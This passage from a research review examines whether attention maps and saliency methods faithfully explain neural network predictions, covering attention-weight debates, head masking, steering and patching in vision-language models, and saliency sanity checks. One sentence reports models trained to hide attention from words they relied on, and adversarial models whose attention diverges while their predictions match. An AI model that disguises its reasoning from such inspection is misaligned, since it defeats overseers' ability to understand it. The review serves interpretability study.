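Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed what the edited weights show. An attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using the same parameters for every text, and training adjusts those parameters together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and searched for new weights separately for each text. The IMDb test set has 4,356 reviews, and perhaps no single attention layer could produce the edited weights for all of them. The search was also easy, since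 the average review has 179 weights to adjust and the prediction is a single number.

An edited map therefore shows what the output layer would do with weights that training might never produce. It does not describe another model that reaches the same answers by attending to other words. Jain and Wallace had noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their edited weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions with equal weights on every position and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. On two news-sorting tasks, the versions with equal weights scored almost as well (0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). They dropped both tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from those tasks, but it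 also means that a heat-map from such a model explains very little. Other tasks depend on attention much more. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report in their 2022 survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that performance fell significantly when Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights in models that work with two texts, as in translation.

They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, to see how much the maps vary when nobody is trying to change them. The maps stayed similar on short film-review sentences from the SST dataset. They varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes, so finding a very different map for one of those notes is less impressive.

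Next, they tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple classifier that processes each word separately and made it combine the words using weights from another source. The table compares its F1 scores with those of the recurrent models.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
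| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple classifier did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights therefore favour informative words, but the test does not show that the recurrent model relied on those words. Weights from a careful human reader might help the simple classifier just as much.

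The adversary in the last row comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own objection. They trained a whole new model *a* to copy the predictions of the original model *b* while moving its attention away from *b*'s, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) also measures how much two sets of weights differ, and a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on making them differ. A single set of parameters now had to work for every text. On IMDb, one such model reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its F1 score was 0.905 and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average. On the diabetes notes, a similar divergence of 0.646 lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690.

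The IMDb result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. Training can produce a model that gives nearly the same answers with very different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should worry anyone who wants an attention map to provide the one true explanation of an answer. Pruthi and colleagues later trained models to put little attention on words that the models demonstrably relied on. But on IMDb and SST, the simple classifier did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. This may be because the adversary's recurrent network carries the verdict to the position of an uninformative word, such as "was", and the attention layer collects it there. The attention map would then correctly show which hidden state the output layer used, but the word at that position would have little to do with the answer.

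The reply thus shows that edited weights alone do not establish a rival explanation. It does not overturn the weak correlations or Serrano and Smith's finding that attention weights are an unreliable guide to the importance of even the attention layer's own inputs.

### Using methods built to measure importance

Bastings and Filippova found the dispute puzzling because better tools already existed. Most papers in the dispute are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the answer is usually meant for a model's developer, who needs it to be faithful more than plausible. Gradient, relevance propagation and removal methods measure how much each word mattered. Researchers were already judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, so Bastings and Filippova asked why they did not use the gradients instead. Computing them takes one line of code and one backward pass.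 Even in machine translation, where researchers first used attention maps to inspect a model, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched words with their translations more accurately than attention did.

This is good advice for anyone who wants to know which inputs matter, but it leaves open which method to use. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared five attribution methods and attention and found only slight agreement among them. That also weakens Jain and Wallace's first premise, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. If the other methods disagree with each other, attention's disagreement with one of them is not clear evidence against attention. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable. Some produce much the same map after researchers randomize a network's parameters. Bastings and Filippova add that a list of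 scores for individual words can hardly explain why a deep network gave its answer. They still think attention's role inside a model is worth studying, as a separate question from which inputs matter.

### Whether a highlighted input supports the answer

Attention weights also don't show whether part of an input made an answer more or less likely, because they are never negative. In a photograph of a junction with two street signs, the second sign could draw heavy attention while making the answer "Mill Lane" less likely, but an attention map would highlight both signs in the same colour.

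Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, developed a test for this. They take the input *x*\* with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and measure how far the model's confidence in its original answer *ŷ* falls:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the score is positive but confidence rises after the input is removed, or the score is negative but confidence falls, the explanation has the wrong direction, which Liu and colleagues call a violation. They averaged their results over three ways of removing an input because any one of them might create unnatural inputs.

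| Violation rate | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight times its gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient adds the sign that raw attention lacks, which shows whether a word counted for or against the model's answer. In one restaurant review that the model classified as negative, the customer praised the service and called something "horrible garbage". Raw attention could only mark both the praise and the insult as support for the negative classification.

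The test counts a violation however small the change in confidence, so regions with almost no effect would produce violations about half the time. The 40% for images therefore does not mean that the most-attended region usually has a strong effect in the wrong direction. Either way, a reader who assumes that the most-attended region supports the answer will often be wrong. Common measures of faithfulness did not reveal this problem because they average over many inputs, which can hide a wrong sign for the top-ranked one. For almost every method that Liu and colleagues tested, violations also became more common as they added layers to the network.

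### From one attention layer to thousands of heads

The recurrent classifiers of 2019 had one or two attention layers. A language model with 13 billion parameters, with 40 attention heads in each of its 40 layers, produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a passage of 100 tokens, according to *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk by one researcher from each side of the debate.

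The mixing of words that caused much of the trouble in recurrent networks also happens in transformers. Labeling a deep layer's attention map with the input words assumes that each position still represents its original word. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues that this assumption is indefensible in the inner layers.

A token's contribution to a layer's output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Cunningham and Cirone found that attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in tokens' contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding the first token, which acts as an attention sink, raised this to 44.9%, and including the direction of the value vectors raised it to 83.4%. These figures concern single layers, so they do not measure how much a token contributes to the final answer.

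*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with activation patching in a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory, where each input position corresponds to a whole number. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. Patching confirmed that primes matter, but the position for 31 had the largest effect on the output despite receiving almost no attention. The position for 11 was not among the ten most important.

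The best evidence in favour of attention comes from a method that learns which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head *h* in layer *ℓ* a coefficient *θ* and score a piece of text *s* by the weighted sum of the attention *A* it receives:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed a random half or so of each example's context 32 times, and fitted *θ* so that the scores predicted how the probability of the model's response would change. Scoring a new text then needs no removals. The scores identified influential text about as well as methods that test many removals on every new example. The learned scores worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model for which a plain average over heads did poorly. When that model answered a question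 about the length of a player's field goals, the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while the learned scores highlighted text related to the answer. The method also worked for sentences in a reasoning model's written reasoning.

Attention weights in transformers therefore contain information about what an answer depends on, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed thousands of interventions to learn how to extract it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions, using the average attention from each head. The method learns only from examples the model answered correctly, so its scores may be less reliable for wrong answers, which people often most want to explain.

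### Two meanings of explanation

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers require only a plausible account of a decision. By that standard, a second map that gives the same answer doesn't count against the first, and researchers should evaluate a map by asking people whether they find it plausible. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of which words were responsible for the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, by this stricter standard, it matters whether a model can produce many different maps for one prediction.

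An attention map can correctly show where a model got its information without showing what its answer depends on. If a photograph contains two identical street signs and the model reads the left one, moving its attention to the right one will not change the answer, because the answer does not depend on the left sign alone. The map therefore fails Jain and Wallace's second premise, that different attention weights should produce a different answer, although it correctly shows which sign the model read. Their premise suits claims about what an answer depends on, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation" makes more sense for claims about where the information came from.

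In the joint talk, Jain accepted that an answer can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. In a recurrent network, attention to the hidden state at the word "was" does not show this, because that state may contain information from "waste". Jain and Wiegreffe now agree that attention in such networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the model and the dataset.

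## The view that a location must be tested by intervention

If attention is a faithful guide in only some models, a person with an attention map still has to find out whether it came from one of them. Many researchers now do this by changing the model while it runs, using the map to choose what to test. If an attention head attends to the street sign, they block that attention or redirect it to the shopfront, and see what happens to the answer.

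### Masking, steering and patching

Suppose a head gives scores of 2 to the street sign, 1 to the shopfront and 0 to the word "name" in the question, which produce attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Masking subtracts a large number, often 10,000, from the score of every token the head should no longer read. If a researcher masks the sign, its weight falls to 0 and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. If masking the sign in a chosen set of heads makes the answer worse, the model needed what those heads were reading. If the answer stays the same, the heads may have been irrelevant, or the information may have reached the answer another way. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when a photograph contains two identical signs, because the model can still read one after the other is removed.

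Another form of masking removes a head's whole output. Setting the output to zero can give later layers an input unlike any that occurred in training. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, therefore replace the head's output with the average output of the other heads in the layer, which reduces this problem.

Attention steering raises the scores of one region and lowers those of the rest of the image by the same amount, *β*:

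$$z'_{j} = \begin{cases} z_j + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is in the chosen region} \\ z_j - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is elsewhere in the image} \\ z_j & \text{if } j \text{ is text} \end{cases}$$

Steering the example head toward the shopfront with *β* = 1 changes the weights to 0.24 for the sign, 0.67 for the shopfront and 0.09 for the word. With *β* = 10,000, the shopfront gets all the attention, so the head stops attending to the question even though the formula doesn't change the text scores. If the model's answer is then about the shop, the heads can control the answer, though the model may not normally rely on them.

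Activation patching uses two runs of the model, a source and a target. The researcher copies one internal state, such as a hidden state or a head's query, from the source run into the target run, changing nothing else. Suppose the sign reads "Oak Street" in the source photograph and "Mill Lane" in the target. If copying one head's output makes the model answer "Oak Street" about the target, that output carried information about the name. But the result would be the same whether the head carried the shapes of the letters or the finished answer. To distinguish these, the researcher needs a pair of inputs for which the two possibilities would lead to different answers.

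### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau call the heads that they steered from one comic panel to another gaze heads. They used comics because the panels give the image clear regions in a known order, and made 500 strips by joining six consecutive panels into one wide picture. For every head, they recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt to the image tokens of each panel. If *A*ₖₖ is the average attention to panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*, then

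$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

Each head's score is the share of its attention that goes to whichever panel the question mentions, so a head that gives that panel 60% scores 0.6. A head that gives it 2% and spends the rest on text scores only 0.02, even though it never attends to a wrong panel. The 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152 were kept, most of them in layers 20 to 28 of 36.

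For the steering test, they generated 500 new strips in which every panel showed a different action in a different place. They asked about the main action in the strip without naming a panel, and steered the 100 gaze heads toward each panel in turn, for 3,000 trials in total. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, then picked the panel that each answer described best. Its pick matched the steered panel in 83.1% of trials, where chance is 16.7%. Steering 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, and steering every head in the model gave 0.9%, because the output became gibberish. Success rose from 45.3% with ten gaze heads to a peak of 83.1% with 100, then fell to 73.0% with 200.

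The heads do not control everything about a description. When Gandikota and Bau changed the target panel every 50 tokens, the content followed their schedule closely (rank correlation 0.87), but the model went on numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as if reading from left to right. On photographs, steering these heads toward an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The method worked less well in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT (39.0% and 35.3%) and failed in Bunny-3B (8.3%). Gandikota and Bau suggest this may be because all three keep the image encoder fixed while the language model learns to use it.

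### Visual retrieval heads

Two months later, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for the heads that a model needs for visual grounding. In this task, the model receives a phrase such as "the man in the red hat" and writes the coordinates of a box around him. They scored each head by its attention to the image tokens inside the correct box. They tried eight versions of the score and judged each by how far accuracy fell after they masked its top-ranked heads. The most important choice was which tokens the attention came from. Masking heads that attended to the right region while the model was writing its answer reduced accuracy more than masking heads that did so while it was processing the prompt.

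Across eleven models and five benchmarks, masking 20 selected heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote correctly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places, which suggests that masking did not simply break the models. Heads found in one model also mattered in others that combined the same language model with a different image encoder, so their role probably depends more on the language model than on the encoder.

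Masking these heads reduced performance more than masking the heads selected by four earlier methods. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Park and colleagues had chosen their score based on its effect on RefCOCO, the same benchmark used in the comparison.

### Twelve ways to find the heads

Gandikota and Bau steered their heads but did not mask them, while Park and colleagues did the reverse. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both tests to the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They also varied three choices that the earlier papers had made differently:

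- The question could name a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck.").
- The attention could come from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the tokens of the answer.
- The images could be comic panels or photographs.

These choices give twelve ways to rank the heads, and Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 from each. Sets from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the images left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the question left 55, and changing the source of the attention left 49. Switching to an equally sensible question or source of attention thus replaced about half of the heads identified as looking at the right place.

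To measure steerability, Kadir and Sonntag showed the model four photographs in a two-by-two grid and a question with four possible answers, one per photograph. They steered the heads toward the photograph with the correct answer *c*, then toward a wrong one *d*, and compared the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{steerability} = P(c \mid \text{steered to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steered to } d)$$

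To measure necessity, they asked the model what a single photograph showed, again with four options, and masked the heads' attention to the whole image. They recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and subtracted the fall for a photograph that showed none of the options. In one run, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.885 with the right photograph and raised it from 0.217 to 0.220 with the wrong one. The necessity score was therefore 0.110 + 0.003, or 0.113.

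The table gives the results for heads found with comics and then with photographs. The random column is the average over 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Question, and where the attention comes from | Steerability | Steerability of random sets | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token (gaze heads) | −0.003, 0.159 | −0.039, 0.092 | −0.009, −0.002 |
| Position, question words | 0.139, 0.169 | 0.061, −0.056 | 0.043, 0.036 |
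| Position, answer tokens | 0.033, 0.073 | −0.079, 0.025 | 0.017, 0.038 |
| Object, last token | −0.303, −0.132 | 0.303, 0.257 | 0.002, −0.002 |
| Object, question words | 0.173, 0.148 | −0.086, 0.147 | 0.116, 0.126 |
| Object, answer tokens (visual retrieval heads) | 0.078, 0.102 | 0.173, 0.084 | 0.030, 0.010 |

None of the twelve sets steered the answer significantly better than the random sets it was compared with. The random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and many of them steered the answer better than any set chosen for where it looks.

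Testing for necessity separated the sets from random ones much more clearly, because masking random heads had almost no effect. All four sets found from the words of the question beat every random set, as did three of the four found from the answer tokens, but none of the four found from the last token did. Kadir and Sonntag compared the two strongest sets with 250 random sets each, and both scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Only these two remained significant after a correction for twelve tests, but the other ten were each compared with only 20 random sets, too few to pass the correction however well they scored.

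The amount of attention a head gives to the image also does not show whether the model needs that head. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image had no effect (a necessity score of −0.002). Masking 400 random heads gave a score of only 0.025, so the effect of masking the two strongest sets is not due to general damage.

Even without the most necessary heads, the model still gave the correct answer a probability of 0.88. These heads mattered more when the model had to find the right photograph in a grid of four. Hiding that photograph from the best set of heads removed 53% of the effect of greying it out completely, while hiding it from the gaze heads removed less than 1%. The much larger losses in Park and colleagues' experiment may have a similar cause, since drawing a box around an object requires finding it.

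Kadir and Sonntag also found at which tokens the necessary heads matter. Masking the strongest set only while the model processed the question and the options did as much damage as masking it everywhere, but masking it only at the last token did none. So the earlier text tokens already hold what the model needs from the image by the time it reaches the last token. This helps explain why heads chosen for where they attend at the last token were unnecessary.

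### Comparing the two steering results

Steering the gaze heads redirected most descriptions in June, but in October it worked no better than steering random heads. The two experiments measured the answer differently. Gandikota and Bau steered the heads the whole time the model was writing a description, while Kadir and Sonntag read the probabilities of four answer letters after a single pass. A description can also be about any panel, whereas a multiple-choice question usually has one correct answer that steering must overcome.

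That freedom is not the whole explanation. Kadir and Sonntag built a second grid in which all four options were correct, and the gaze heads again did about as well as random ones (−0.010 against −0.040 for heads found with comics, and 0.134 against 0.127 for heads found with photographs).

The judge's rules in the first experiment also affected the comparison with random heads. Gandikota and Bau counted a steered answer as a miss if it was almost identical to the unsteered one, so random heads that change nothing would score 0%, not the 16.7% expected by chance. This is probably why random heads scored 0.0% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 1.3% in Qwen3-VL-2B. The rule does not inflate the 83.1%.

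Both experiments used a steering strength of 10,000, so strength alone cannot explain why they disagree. But it may explain why random heads did so well in the second experiment. Those heads normally gave only about 5% of their attention to the image. Steering at this strength moves all of their attention to one photograph, so a hundred heads that normally attend mostly to text now add information about that photograph, which could well change the answer.

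With gentler steering, the chosen heads did stand out. In a small trial at a strength of 3, the two sets found from the words of object questions had steerability of 0.869 and 0.789, against averages of −0.103 and 0.204 for random sets. The gaze heads found with comics scored 0.308, against −0.134. Each set was compared with only five random ones, so Kadir and Sonntag treat the result as suggestive. Gentler steering also worked on the comics, where a strength of 10 still gave 79.8%.

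The weakest part of the first experiment is its control. Gandikota and Bau compared the gaze heads with a single random set of heads, and the result depended on how they drew that set. A set drawn from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores redirected the answer 38.6% of the time instead of 14.6%. Neither paper measured how much random sets vary on the comics, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

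The October results are therefore consistent with the finding that gaze heads can redirect a description, but they show that success at strong steering does not make a set of heads special, and that the model can do these tasks without the gaze heads. Tests on eight other models were more favourable to the gaze heads, whose steerability was above zero in seven of them, while the random sets stayed close to zero or below. But those tests also used one random set per model, the practice that Kadir and Sonntag criticise.

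### One trial of letter retrieval

Steering and masking both change where heads look, but neither identifies the information a head carries. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used activation patching to identify it. Their images have four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the model must name the letter inside a given shape. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model produces the letter right after the colon.

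Each trial pairs two images that contain the same shapes in a different order and have no letters in common. Here is a pair that follows their rules:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | circle, B | square, M | heart, D | star, W | Letter inside the heart? | D |
| Target | star, T | heart, P | circle, K | square, R | Letter inside the star? | T |

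The researchers copy one state from the source run into the target run and see which letter the model gives. There are five informative answers:

- **T** means that the copied state changed nothing.
- **D** means that it carried the source's finished answer, since D appears nowhere in the target image.
- **K** means that it carried a location. The heart was in panel 3 of the source, and the model has read panel 3 of the target.
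- **P** means that it carried the request. The model has looked for a heart in the target image.
- **R** means that it carried the source's layout. The model has still looked for a star, but in panel 4, where the source has it.

Gandikota and colleagues first copied the whole hidden state at the colon, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the model almost always answered T. From layer 23 to layer 29, K was the most common answer, peaking at 78.6%. From layer 30 on, the model answered D in at least 95% of cases. The state at the colon therefore holds a location before it holds a letter. An attention map that highlights the panel could not show this order.

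To find the components responsible, they patched all 1,152 heads one at a time, chose the most effective ones, and tested them together on 500 new pairs. They found four groups.

**Binding heads** identify which panel the question is about. They act at the word for the shape, in layers 15 to 21. Copying the outputs of 16 of them changed the answer to K in 85.9% of cases, against at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Further tests patched only parts of the most effective heads in these layers. Copying the queries of eight heads made the model look for the source's shape and answer P (81.0%), and giving eight heads the source's image keys made it answer R (83.1%). Doing both changed the answer to K (95.0%). The queries therefore carry what to look for, the keys carry what each panel contains, and the heads match the two. This supports a claim about operation, because matching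 predicts a different letter for each of the three changes.

**Relay heads** carry the location from the word for the shape to the colon. Copying the values that 16 of them read moved the answer to K in 87.5% of cases. Relay heads are also necessary here, since the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases when the researchers stopped these heads from reading the text, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads.

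**Gaze heads** use the location to read the panel. Copying the queries of 32 heads changed the answer to K in 74.0% of cases. When the researchers left the queries alone but let these heads read the contents of the source image, the model looked in the correct panel and reported the source's letter there (B in the example) in 93.7% of cases.

Language heads help put the answer into the language of the question. To find these heads, the researchers used coloured shapes without letters and asked about the shapes in English, German, French or Chinese. Copying the outputs of 16 language heads changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape it named. Copying the outputs of the gaze heads changed the shape in 82.0% of cases and never the language.

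The gaze heads were sufficient but not necessary, which fits the October results. When only these 32 heads at the colon and the word for the shape had access to the image, the model still answered correctly 95.1% of the time. But when the researchers hid the image from the gaze heads, it was still correct in 88.2% of cases, because it had already read the letter at the tokens between the shape word and the colon. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when those tokens lost access to the image as well.

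This experiment also included a better control for the 100 gaze heads from June. Copying the gaze heads' queries moved the answer to K in 64.2% of cases. Copying queries from random heads, which the researchers redrew for every pair, never did so in more than 2.1%. Patching may be a fairer test than strong steering because the model itself produced the copied query. The two papers share their first and last authors, so this is not an independent replication.

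### What the gaze ranking leaves out

Gandikota and colleagues counted how many heads from each group appear among the 100 gaze heads from June, which were selected only by where they look. The binding row includes two more heads whose queries or keys mattered.

| Group | Heads | Among the 100 gaze heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Relay heads | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
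| Gaze heads found by patching | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Language heads | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

Attention to the region that the model is describing therefore reveals the heads that read it, but very few of those that determine which region is read. One reason is that the gaze score measures attention from the last token, whereas the binding heads act earlier, at the word for the shape. When the researchers measured the gaze score again on the letter task, 6 of the 18 binding heads ranked in the top 100. A different map might reveal more of them, but a map over the image could not show what the relay heads do, because they fetch the location from the text.

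A map of where a model looks may not explain its mistakes. Gandikota and colleagues gave a model strips of ten panels and asked it, for example, for the letter inside every heart. Its most common error was to skip a panel. When it did, the gaze heads usually attended to the panel whose letter the model wrote next, so a map would show the model reading what it reported. Yet in 92.1% of skips, a classifier trained on the hidden states could still identify the last panel the model had written down. The model had kept track of its place and read a letter correctly, but had chosen the wrong panel to read.

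Patching also showed how the model keeps its place in a list. It might count its answers, record which panels it has used, or record only its position along the strip. To test this, the researchers took a run that had already given the letters in panels 2 and 4, and copied its state at the comma into a target run with hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and no answers yet. A count of two would make the target run skip two hearts and read panel 3. A record of panels 2 and 4 would make it read panel 1, and a record of position would make it read panel 6, the first heart after panel 4. When the state was copied at layers 13 to 18, the model mostly read panel 3, and at layer 20 it read panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The model therefore counts its answers first, then uses the count to work out its position. An attention map could show which panel came next, but not which of these methods the model used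 to find it.

### Locating an object and naming it

The same region of an image can also serve different purposes. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 drew a box around a given object with how they listed the objects in the same photographs. They used only photographs in which the model detected the object but no longer detected it after they had painted it out, so the model was not guessing from the background.

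The researchers first replaced the visual tokens that overlapped the object with an average token. In InternVL-3.5, accuracy at drawing boxes fell from 72.6% to 11.3%, and accuracy at naming objects fell from 83.3% to 33.2%. Replacing a similar number of random tokens barely affected either task. When they instead replaced the 16% of tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, naming accuracy fell only to 71.0%. For naming, the object's outline was a much better guide than integrated gradients to which tokens the model relied on.

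Both tasks therefore depend on the same part of the picture. But when Schaumlöffel and colleagues traced the effect through the model, the most important heads for the two tasks were largely different, although the tasks shared some early processing. Drawing a box also depended on the heads that mattered for naming, which suggests the model identifies an object before it locates it. A map with the object in red would look right for either task, so it could not show which one the model was doing.

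The models also use the tokens differently in the two tasks. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within the object's outline, none of the models got worse at naming the object. They conclude that the model draws its box around whatever area the object's tokens fill, largely regardless of their arrangement. That fits LLaVA-1.5, whose boxes were almost as accurate after shuffling, but it fits InternVL-3.5 less well, since its box accuracy fell from 72.6% to 37.7%.

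### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

All of these interventions need access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can run them only on models with public weights. Most of the detailed results come from one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the main patching tests on five models from other families, and the pattern held in most of them. In Gemma-3-12B and Idefics3-8B, however, copying the state at the colon moved the answer to the source's panel in only 30.5% and 38.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

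Whether a head is necessary also depends on the model's size. Masking the image from the gaze heads left only 25.5% of answers correct in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but did no harm in the 32-billion-parameter version. Stopping the relay heads from attending to the text severely impaired the 8-billion-parameter version but did not harm the largest. Larger models seem to have more alternative routes, so masking a small group of heads may reveal less about them.

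Letters in shapes made the five-answer test possible, but they are much simpler than ordinary photographs. When the model had to name a drawing of an object in each panel, copying the outputs of the same 32 gaze heads changed the object it named in only 9.8% of cases. Copying the outputs of another set of heads, found by a new search, did so in 86.1%. The evidence from photographs is encouraging but less detailed. When the model listed the objects in a photograph, the gaze heads usually attended more to the object it would name next than to the one it had just named. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the object it had just named, it named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

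## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Steering, masking and patching test particular attention heads, whereas a saliency map summarises a whole network. To test a map, some researchers change the network's weights and check whether the map changes. Others remove the pixels the map ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

A network's weights hold what it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to tell a street sign from a shopfront. If a saliency map still highlights the sign, the highlighting must come from something other than what the network learned, such as the sharp contrast between the lettering and its background.

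### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several popular methods by randomizing a trained model's weights. In one test, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained. After each change, they redrew the map for the same picture and compared it with the original map.

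For ImageNet photographs, they randomized the network Inception v3 in 17 stages. They also used small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

Four measures compare the maps from before and after randomization. The first ranks the pixels in each map by score and correlates the two rankings, and the second does the same after dropping the minus signs. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, spread and pattern of scores in small patches, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. Dropping the minus signs can change the correlation greatly. If four pixels score 3, −2, 1 and 0 before randomization and −3, 2, 1 and 0 after it, the rank correlation is −0.8 with the signs and 1 without them.

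In a separate experiment, they shuffled the labels among the training pictures and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has to memorise its training pictures, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, we cannot learn anything from the maps about how pictures relate to labels.

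| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map still marks most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that produces cleaner pictures, failed the test. So did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray. The maps from the trained network and a fully randomized one were almost indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had been trained.

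Whether integrated gradients passed depends on the measure. The correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random if the signs of the map values were kept, but stayed high if they were ignored. In the unsigned maps, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomization. Grad-CAM passed, but by SSIM its maps from Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

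The outline survives because multiplying the gradient by the input gives every black pixel around a white MNIST digit a score of 0. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a picture by random numbers instead of a gradient, the picture's structure still dominated the result.

### Edge detectors and guided backpropagation

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Edges often outline the object in a photograph, so an edge map can look like a sensible explanation of how any classifier identified the object.

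Even a plain gradient can pick out the edges in an image when the network has learned nothing. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a filter has the arbitrary weights 1, 1 and −1. At each pixel, the filter adds the left neighbour to the pixel itself and subtracts the right neighbour. The network replaces negative results with 0 and adds up the rest. Only the last dark pixel gives a negative result (1 + 1 − 5 = −3), so the filter adds nothing to the total there. Leaving aside the ends of the row, the gradient of the total with respect to each pixel is then 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, which changes only around the edge between the dark and bright pixels.

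Guided backpropagation strengthens this effect. In the networks in question, most units are rectified, meaning that they replace negative values with zero. An ordinary gradient passes back through such a unit only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal *R* to be positive:

$$R_{l} = \mathbf{1}[f_l > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0]\;R_{l+1}$$

Here *f* is the unit's activation and each **1** equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The signal that reaches the lowest layer is therefore never negative. The method multiplies each active filter by its signal and adds the result to the map at the place where the filter was active.

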